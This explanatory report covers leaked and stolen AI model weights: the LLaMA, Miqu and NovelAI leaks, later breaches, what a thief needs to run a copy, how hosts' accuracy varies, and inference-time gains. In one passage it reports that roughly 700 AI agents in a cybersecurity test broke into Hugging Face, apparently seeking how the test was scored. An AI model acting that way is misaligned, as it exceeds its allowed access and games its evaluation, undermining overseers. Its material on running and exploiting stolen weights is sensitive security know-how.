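# Leaked or stolen AI model weights in outside hands: how a copy can match or beat the developer's, and how anyone can tell

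## Model weights and the known cases of leaks

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that use those numbers, they determine what the model computes. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude have many billions of weights, which their developers store in ordinary computer files. Most commercial developers keep these files private and sell access to the model's answers. In a few cases, however, someone with access has posted a file online or an intruder has taken one. An outside operator is any person or group, licensed or unauthorised, that runs a model developed by someone else. Such an operator can write different software around the model or train it further, and the resulting system may perform better than the developer's own.

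Documented leaks are rare, so most of the evidence about what outside operators achieve comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. This evidence applies only partly to stolen weights, because a thief may have neither the documentation nor the matching software that lawful users usually get with a complete file.

### What the file holds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Three words make about four tokens on average, according to the research organisation RAND (2024).) To produce an answer, a program turns the input tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. Out of the last layer comes one score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the model's vocabulary, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

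$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. It can do all of this without the developer's involvement. The same weights in the same architecture give the same probabilities on any machine, apart from small rounding differences, so a copy can in principle equal the original.

Training sets the weights in stages. In the first and largest run, the developer's software feeds the model general text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions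 and declines certain requests.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. One model can have dozens of them, so a "leaked" model could be a raw text predictor, a half-finished experiment or the finished product. A claim that an outsider's copy is better than the developer's is also ambiguous, because the comparison could be with the version that leaked, the product on sale today or something the developer has not released.

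A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 35 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 took up terabytes.

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens once the weights exist. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, was a little more cautious in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*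 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that a thief can't always infer the full architecture and needs some machine-learning skill to run the model, but that these are small obstacles compared with producing the weights.

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can watch how people use it, block an account, change the model or switch it off. The developer has none of these controls over a copied file, which works without any connection to the developer. Every copy is complete, so removing the file from one website doesn't affect the copies people have already downloaded. This is why RAND calls such leaks irreversible.

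The developer still has the advantage that it can keep training its model, while the copy stays as it was when it was leaked or stolen. When Rodriguez asked whether this limits the value of stolen weights, Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. For a country in an economic race, an old model loses value as newer ones appear, although the theft might still save the country years. Someone who wants to do one particular terrible thing needs only a model that can do it, even if the developer has since built better ones.

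### Copied weights, unauthorised use and distillation

Journalists often call something a "leak" when no file has changed hands. In April 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies because it was good at finding security flaws. A handful of people in a private Discord chat had reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They were still using it when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

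Despite the headline, the article describes only use of the model. The group sent requests to it on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore cut these users off, and they had no file to retrain or pass on. David Lindner of Contrast Security, a security executive quoted in the article, concluded that China must already have breached the model too, but he inferred this from how easily the chat group got in and offered no direct evidence.

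Criminals also steal access to hosted language models for money, a practice called LLMjacking. They steal a company's credentials, resell the access, and leave the company with the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Stolen access comes with the hardware to run the model, but a thief who steals the weights has to find that hardware. That may be one reason criminals seem to go after accounts more than weights.

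Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone sends the model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains a second model to answer in the same way. The second model can have a different size and architecture. In September 2026, three US agencies (the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to leading American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

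RAND counts distillation among its 38 ways of attacking model weights because it set out to cover mimicry as well as theft and copying. That makes sense when considering what the developer loses, but it is confusing when the question is what the outsider holds. Someone who distilled a model never had its weights and so cannot run an exact copy of it. A provenance test, which checks whether one model's weights were derived from another's, should also come out negative, however similar the two models' outputs are.

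### The leaks of 2022 to 2024

Three cases of copied weights are well known, and they differ a lot in how the file got out. The earliest involved NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-assisted stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022 an intruder got into the company's code repositories, and within days its source code and the weights of its image model were circulating on file-sharing networks and the forum 4chan. NovelAI acknowledged the breach. Its image model was a derivative model, meaning one made by changing another model's weights. NovelAI had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights had been public since August. Hobbyists already had free software that ran Stable Diffusion, so the stolen file was unusually easy to use, and by most accounts they soon blended the leaked weights into models of their own.

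Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and gave the files to researchers who applied for them. By 8 March, when The Verge reported on the leak, anyone could find a copy online. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, as he understands it, one person who had the weights published them. He does not regard the leak as a major security event, because Meta was handing the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to open it up anyway. Meta did publish its successor, Llama 2, that July. The leak still had large effects, because outsiders went on to train many models from LLaMA.

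Of the three leaks, Miqu is the most relevant to whether a copy can beat the developer's own models. On about 28 January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" uploaded files labelled "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. The uploader did not name the model's maker, but VentureBeat described several clues. The upload page specified the same prompt format, or pattern of markers around a user's text, as the French company Mistral used for its models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether the name was short for "MIstral QUantized". The model's answers also seemed too good to come from an unknown newcomer. Some users suspected that Mistral had planted the file itself, since the company tended to release models with little fanfare.

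The guess turned out to be right, but the clues were weak. Anyone can copy a prompt format or pick a suggestive name. A model that a hobbyist had fine-tuned from one of Mistral's public models would also have used the same format, with no leak involved.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, settled the matter on 31 January when he admitted on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers, and had finished the main training run on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B (September 2023). So Miqu, like NovelAI's model, was a derivative of weights that another company had published. Mensch did not say whether the watermark, a mark planted so that the developer can recognise a copy, had led Mistral to the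 customer. He left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

In early informal tests, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, on most measures, and beat the paid Mistral Medium on some, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. TechBriefly reported mixed results from two testers. A user called N8 Programs ran a version of the file with roughly 4 bits per weight on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in written dialogue. It scored 83.5, ahead of Mistral Medium and every other language model except GPT-4. The other tester gave Miqu German exams on data protection. It answered 17 of 18 questions correctly but ignored an instruction to acknowledge information with "OK", while Mixtral answered every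 question correctly and followed the instruction.

The exam result is almost no evidence about which model is better. If a model answers 95% of such questions correctly in the long run, it will get all 18 right with probability $0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$ and exactly 17 right with probability $18 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{17} \approx 0.38$, so the same model could easily have produced both scores. The ignored instruction is a real difference, but it is a single quirk. The EQ-Bench figure is more interesting, though it comes from one enthusiast's run on one narrow test. N8 Programs pointed out that EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a correlation across many models does not guarantee that any particular model is as good at MMLU as at EQ-Bench.

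A more basic problem with reading these tests as a win for outsiders is that they compared Miqu with other Mistral models. Nobody outside Mistral could compare it with the uncompressed original, because that file had not leaked. One user posted an "unquantized" version, but converting the numbers back to a longer format cannot restore the precision lost in compression. Even if Miqu was better than Mistral Medium at judging emotions, the people running it had not improved anything. They had a compressed copy of a model that Mistral already possessed and that Mensch called old.

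### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model between January 2025 and early December 2026. The closest case is a breach at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, according to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026). On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it revised this to say that the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

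It is unclear whether "incomplete" here means that parts of the weights were missing or that training was unfinished, and two Chinese-language reports differ. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, used a term meaning "not whole", while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, wrote "unfinished" and called the weights semi-finished goods. A fragment with layers missing is close to useless by itself, but a checkpoint from an unfinished training run works, and its holder can train it further. The press reports do not say whose models these were. Given what Fireworks sells, many were probably customised versions of open-weight models, in which case only the customer's changes would be secret. Fireworks linked the intruders to a group that resells stolen access to language models, so the weights may not have been their target.

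Several other intrusions in 2026 took or exposed things that people easily confuse with weights:

- **Mistral, May.** A group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, a machine-written entry in an incident database. Mistral confirmed a breach and said that core systems and user data were unaffected. The entry does not mention weights, and "core systems" is too vague to rule them in or out.
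- **Hugging Face, July.** Intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but it was still checking whether partners' or customers' data was affected when it published Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).
- **Anthropic, October.** Researchers at the security startup Cathedral entered the company's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it had exposed no model weights or source code, as eSecurity Planet reported that month in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...*
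- **Cursor, November disclosure.** An intruder whose trail led back to Fireworks reached internal tools and source code at this maker of AI programming software, and used the access to spread a tampered extension to as many as 5,000 users, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque*.

Only Anthropic's statement deals with weights directly. In the Fireworks case, the statement that there was "no evidence" of access to models lasted about a month, which is a reason to treat all such early statements as provisional. Stolen source code can also matter, because it may well contain the architecture, one of the two things RAND says a thief still needs after getting the weights file.

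### Who might want the weights

RAND sorts potential attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. The categories measure resources and skill, and each includes the capacities of those below it. Nevo put rough figures on them in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

| Category | Typical actor | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
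| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | Capable hacker, or a group making a low-priority attempt | Often one person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Large criminal group, or an employee with access | Dozens of people (for a group) | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Mostly states | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million |
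| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable few states | Possibly thousands, with years of preparation | Possibly $1 billion |

Nevo said that attackers at the lower levels mostly act for money or amusement. States have strategic reasons. OC3 groups insiders with crime syndicates, even though insiders may have little skill or money, because insiders already have access and many of the same defences work against both.

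LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who already had the file and so faced no technical barrier. This risk grows quickly with the number of people who have access. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, so the chance that at least one does is almost two in three. Meta and Mistral had also given the files to people outside the company, whom they presumably knew less well than their own staff.

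AI agents are hard to place on this scale because it measures attackers by people and dollars. Hugging Face attributed the July intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. In an August 2026 investigation, the independent evaluator METR identified the intruders as agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test, about 700 of which joined the attack. A small group that can run hundreds of capable agents at once could have some of the capacity that RAND attributed only to large institutions. The agents in the July intrusion, however, seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, not for weights.

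The known leaks are also a skewed sample of whatever leaks and thefts have occurred. NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu became public because someone posted the files online. A state that took a checkpoint would have good reason to run it in secret, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts since 2024 is therefore decent evidence that nobody has posted a frontier model online, but much weaker evidence that no outsider has one.

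## What it takes to run a copy well

A weights file does nothing until someone loads it into suitable software on suitable hardware. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the necessary settings with the file, but the licensed companies that run these models still get noticeably different results from the same weights. Someone with a stolen file may have to work out the settings themselves.

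### What the weights file reveals

A weights file is a list of tables of numbers, each with its dimensions and usually a name that hints at its role. A thief can therefore work out much of the architecture from the file, as one participant pointed out in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*. The list doesn't include every operation between the tables. For example, it may not show the activation function, a simple formula that the program applies to each number between multiplications. If the model uses a standard activation function, the participant suggested, the thief can try each standard function to see which tests best.

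Another participant thought that reconstruction could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contains. The top of that range is hard to believe, since no developer has spent anything close to that on inventing an architecture. As an example, the participant said that Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of work to get running properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. They also expected that anyone able to steal the weights could steal important parts of the code, which would answer most of the open questions.

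| Component | What it does | Does the weights file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Fixes the order of calculations | Mostly, but not every operation |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | Only how many tokens there are, not which text each number stands for |
| Input format | Marks where each speaker's text begins and ends | No |
| Sampling settings | Control how the program picks a token from the probabilities | No |
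| Serving software | Loads the weights, runs the model and reads its output | No |
| Hardware | Holds the weights and does the arithmetic | Only the minimum memory |
| Output checks | Prevent or repair malformed answers | No |

Some file formats store the tokenizer and input format with the weights. Miqu leaked in one of these, GGUF, which helps explain how hobbyists got it running within days.

Sampling settings look like a detail, but they can change a model's scores a lot. The most important is the temperature $T$, by which the program divides every score before it computes the probabilities:

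$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If one token's score is 1 higher than another's, the first is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. A second setting, top-p, limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, investigated complaints about strange test scores from its K2 Thinking model. A significant portion of the complaints came from users who had chosen the wrong settings, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

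The serving software has to support the model's architecture. For a conventional model, an operator can use free programs such as vLLM and SGLang. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has two unusual components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the work of supporting them efficiently. The vLLM team previewed its integration a week before Moonshot published the weights, so lawful users could run the model on the day of release. A thief with an equally unusual, unreleased model would have to write the serving code or steal it.

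### Memory and hardware

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips (mostly GPUs) with fast memory of their own. A model with $N$ weights at $b$ bits each takes up $N \times b / 8$ bytes. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about 1.04 trillion weights, and a server with eight accelerators of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes in total:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Room left on one server |
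|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,080 GB | None; the weights need at least two servers |
| 8 | 1,040 GB | 88 GB |
| 4 | 520 GB | 608 GB |

The 8-bit version fits in theory, but an operator needs memory for more than the weights. To avoid repeating work, the program stores intermediate results for every token of every conversation in progress, so longer texts need more memory. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* therefore gives 16 H200 or H20 accelerators as the smallest unit for 8-bit weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. With the 141-gigabyte H200, that is twice as many chips as the weights alone would need. Quantising to 4 bits would leave plenty of room on one server but could reduce accuracy.

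Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion weights. Like K2, it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks (16 of 896 in K3). This greatly reduces computation, but the operator still has to keep all the blocks in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) gives the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already done most of the possible compression. Holding the file in memory would take at least 12 of the 141-gigabyte accelerators.

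The testing company Artificial Analysis ran K3 on eight newer B300 accelerators, which have more memory (*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*). Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for a production service with many users, but a thief who wants one working copy needs far fewer. If an accelerator costs $5 an hour to rent (an assumed round figure), eight cost $40 an hour, and $10,000 pays for ten days.

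### The Kimi K2 case

The best-documented example of a good copy of the weights giving bad results is Kimi K2 on vLLM. The operator was lawful, the weights were published, and the developer, Moonshot, eventually helped. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce K2's performance at tool calling, in which the model writes a structured request for a program to do something, such as search the web. A call is valid if the software can read it and it matches the description of an available tool. On a test set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. The same model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid.

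The engineer found three faults, none of them in the weights:

- **A missing marker.** K2's template, a small program that turns a conversation into one long text, has an option that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. The tokenizer accepted this option only through a catch-all parameter. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only options that a tokenizer declares by name, so it silently dropped this one. The input ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. The engineer tracked this down by building the input separately and sending it to vLLM as plain text, which fixed most of the failures.
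- **A mangled empty field.** Some conversations contained earlier tool calls with an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. K2's template could only handle plain text, so it copied the list's brackets and quotation marks into the input.
- **A parser that was too strict.** K2 normally labels its tool calls in the form "functions.search:2". If a conversation contains labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes imitates them. vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the output, looked for the full stop in the label. When there was none, it threw away an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming old labels before they reach the model.

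Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer settings, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. The post's results table lists 1,325 attempted tool calls in the rerun, 1,007 valid and 318 invalid, but its text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors. The discrepancy is unexplained, though the figures may come from two different runs. By either count, the repaired setup made at least four times as many valid calls as before, and about three quarters as many as Moonshot's service.

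The remaining errors had a different cause. The model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, for instance an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. K2 has the same weakness on Moonshot's machines, but there a component called the Enforcer prevents it from mattering. While the model writes a tool call, the Enforcer allows only the set $A$ of tokens that can lead to a tool on offer:

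$$p_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} & \text{if } i \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Moonshot got its perfect official score by running the weights with the Enforcer, so anyone who downloaded the weights got only part of what Moonshot had tested. Outsiders can make up for the missing part. In November 2025, all 1,703 tool calls that the hosting company Fireworks made with K2 Thinking were valid, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

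A thief would easily find some of these faults, such as a model that rambles on instead of replying, and the engineer traced that one with a single well-chosen experiment. But the engineer also had an official score to aim for and could ask Moonshot what the labels should look like. Someone who stole a released model could still send requests to the developer's public service and compare the answers. A thief with an unreleased model has nothing to compare it against, and may not be able to tell a badly configured model from a weak checkpoint.

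### How Moonshot checks other hosts

Moonshot first published a tool-calling test for companies that host K2. The test replays a fixed set of requests and compares the host's behaviour with Moonshot's own, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes. With the release of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot expanded this into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six parts:

- A preliminary check that the host enforces the right sampling settings. A host has to pass this before the other tests begin.
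- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images.
- MMMU Pro, which checks how the host prepares varied images for the model.
- AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The long answers bring out cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss.
- The tool-calling test, which measures whether the model calls tools on the same requests as the official service, and whether the calls are valid.
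- SWE-Bench, in which the model fixes bugs in real software. Moonshot has not released its version of this part.

A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 accelerators each, or 240 accelerator-hours. At the rate assumed above, that costs $1,200, which is trivial for a hosting company, and H20s probably rent for less.

A pass shows that whatever model the host runs does about as well as the official service on these tasks. It does not prove that the host is running exactly the published weights, which is checked with statistical tests of the model's identity. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the results, since it competes with the hosts it grades. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* used the project to advertise the company's own service as better at tool calling.

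### The same model at different hosts

Independent measurements now exist too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves. The company first runs the official weights on its own or rented machines, following the developer's recommendations. It then gives every host the same three tests, which cover tool calling, hard science questions and recall from long documents. If a host scores $a_k$ on test $k$ and the reference copy scores $r_k$, the index is

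$$\frac{100\%}{3}\left(\frac{a_1}{r_1} + \frac{a_2}{r_2} + \frac{a_3}{r_3}\right)$$

Hosts lost accuracy for mundane reasons. With GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, some hosts limited the length of answers, which cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The worst of these scored half the reference score or less on the science questions. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling against 37% for the reference, because hosts read and format tool calls differently. A host with only that problem would get an index of about 86%. Some hosts also produced far less reasoning than others at the same requested setting. Microsoft had this problem in 2025, when its Azure service scored badly with gpt-oss-120b. A Microsoft employee told the programmer Simon Willison that the cause was an old version of vLLM, which ignored the reasoning setting and treated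 every request as "medium".

Accuracy can vary widely between hosts of the same model. Fifteen hosts of gpt-oss-120b ranged from 78% (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock) of the reference score in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Price is a poor guide to accuracy. Among the GLM-5.2 hosts with a listed price and an accuracy score, the cheapest (DeepInfra) and the most expensive (Scaleway) both reached only about three quarters of the reference score, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*.

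Some outside hosts clearly beat the developer on speed and price. The table below combines figures from four Artificial Analysis pages: *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, *Kimi K3 (Low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the developer page *Kimi*, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*. "Max" and "Low" are settings for how long the model reasons.

| Model | Service | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy against reference |
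|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | Z.ai (developer) | $5.01 | 25.1 | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | Supernova, 4-bit | $2.22 | 11.3 | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | Bitdeer AI | $2.22 | 6.6 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 (Low) | Moonshot (developer) | $2.37 | 16.8 | No score |
| Kimi K3 (Low) | Nebius | $1.81 | 3.4 | No score |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) | DeepSeek (developer) | $1.77 | 21.8 | No score |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) | DigitalOcean | $2.20 | 12.1 | No score |

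The GLM-5.3 comparison is the cleanest. Supernova charged less than half as much as Z.ai and was more than twice as fast, with no measurable loss of accuracy, even though it ran the model at 4 bits per weight and the reference copy used 8. Nebius was almost five times as fast as Moonshot and about a quarter cheaper, but without an accuracy score, we can't rule out that it sacrificed some quality to achieve this. Artificial Analysis estimates how long each host takes per task by dividing the number of tokens the model typically needs by the host's speed, rather than by timing real tasks. Outside hosts aren't always cheaper, since DeepSeek remained the cheapest host of its own model.

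Earlier data from China show a similar pattern. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests from the last quarter of 2025 and found that most hosts of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's price, while speeds varied widely. They estimated that sending each request to a well-chosen host would have made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average than DeepSeek's own service, and Qwen3-32B 37.8% cheaper than the official price. Several of the researchers work for a company that runs a service for routing requests this way, and the team did not check whether the answers were equally good.

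There is little evidence that any outside host beats a developer on accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, Together AI and Parasail scored 101% with Kimi K3, against 100% for Moonshot. Chance could easily produce a one-point difference, and with 11 hosts some will come out above 100%. A faithful copy computes the same probabilities as the original, so good serving software can preserve accuracy but add little to it. To get better answers than a well-run official service, an outside operator has to build a better harness around the model or change the weights.

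### Whether serving a stolen model pays

All these hosts run their models lawfully, and many get help from the developer. Moonshot, for example, gives hosts test versions before release. A thief would be in a weaker position. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a thief could not profit by selling public access to a stolen model. Even a state such as Russia, he writes, lacks the accelerators and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price.

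Running a copy costs much less per token when it has many users, because an accelerator can work on many requests at once. Suppose a server costs $40 an hour. If it serves one user at 100 tokens a second, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at $111 per million. If it serves 100 users at 50 tokens a second each, it produces 18 million, at $2.22 per million. These numbers are made up but plausible. For comparison, Moonshot's list price for Kimi K3's output is $15 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. At that price, a seller with few customers would lose money, while a busy one could make a good profit.

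The choice of chips also affects cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that, with the free software of the time, Nvidia's accelerators were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's for running GLM-5.3 at one fairly high speed. A thief who can't buy the best chips could face a similar cost disadvantage.

The host comparisons weaken one part of Banerjee's argument, because Supernova and Nebius undercut the developers of the models they serve. A developer therefore has no automatic cost advantage, and a thief has no training costs to recover either. The successful hosts do have plenty of hardware, and customers can find them openly. A thief who advertised for customers would risk detection. Banerjee notes that the developer could query the public service to check whether the model is its own, for instance with a secret passphrase it had trained the model to respond to. The risk of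 detection seems a stronger obstacle than price, at least for a thief who wants to stay hidden.

Banerjee's one exception is a stolen model that is not yet on sale and offers the best performance for its price, which might attract buyers. He assumes the developer would respond by releasing its best model and using its greater scale to outcompete the thief, though he wonders in a footnote whether corporate bureaucracy might slow the developer down. A thief could also sell the file to another state, possibly for $100 million or more. He doubts it would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

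Little of this applies to a state that wants the model for its own use. It has no customers to win, and it can keep the model on a private network where the developer can't test it. A hundred servers at $40 an hour each would cost about $35 million a year, less than half the $78 million RAND cited for training GPT-4. The state could also accept slow or expensive service that no paying customer would tolerate. Banerjee himself sees the most value in this kind of theft. In his example, a lagging country steals an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast, and uses it to catch up. Without such a boost, he thinks the model may be much less worth stealing.

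An unreleased model is the hardest kind to run well from the weights alone. But a state could assign a large team to the problem, and would probably try to steal the developer's code along with the weights.

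## Getting more from the same weights

An operator can leave the weights unchanged and still control what goes into the model, how long it reasons, how many times it tries and what other software does with its answers. Much of this work goes into the harness, the set of tools, prompts and control programs that lets a model act as an agent. Nobody has published measurements of how much these methods improve a stolen model, so the evidence comes from open-weight models and from closed models that outsiders used through the developer's own service. The same methods should work on a stolen copy that runs properly, provided the operator can pay for the extra computing.

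### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may take far more progress than ten points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into a common unit. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute $C$, and some technique then raises its performance to a higher level. If a model without the technique would need training compute $C'$ to reach that level, then

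$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have. Three of the estimates involve no further training at all:

| Technique | Gain | Comparison behind the estimate | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) | More than 26 | On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and examples beat GPT-3 with 175 billion weights and none | 5 to 50 times as much |
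| Chain of thought (prompting the model to reason step by step) | About 9 | On school mathematics problems, Google's 62-billion-weight PaLM improved more from this than from growing to 540 billion weights | Up to 10 times as much |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible solutions and tests them) | More than 10 | On short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting | About 80 times as much |

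The researchers searched published results, rather than running new experiments, for cases where a technique made a small model outperform a larger one. They then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. Both versions of GPT-3 had trained on the same amount of text, for example, so the ratio is $175/6.7 \approx 26$. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure, and the gains varied a lot between tests. On two other benchmarks, few-shot prompting helped only about as much as doubling training compute.

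These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they describe models that answered straight away unless prompted otherwise. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default, so an operator gains much less by asking for it. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI applied the same measure to the first models trained this way, such as OpenAI's o1. On mathematics and science tests, it estimated their gain over their predecessors at about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

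Epoch AI attributed about half of the effect in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the new training and half to longer reasoning at run time, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If the two contributions multiply, each is worth a factor of about 3 ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). Epoch AI had to guess which older model each new one was built on, and it calls the estimates highly uncertain.

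The part of this gain that comes from training is stored in the weights, so a thief gets it with a finished reasoning model but not with an early checkpoint. The rest comes from the tokens the model generates when it runs, and is available to anyone who can pay for them.

### Longer reasoning

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for inference compute, the computing used to run a model. Increasing inference compute tenfold has about the same effect as increasing training compute fivefold ($10^{0.7} \approx 5$). Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas because the benefit depends on the task.

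The best current measurements come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than testers usually allow, using one simple harness throughout.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
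|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
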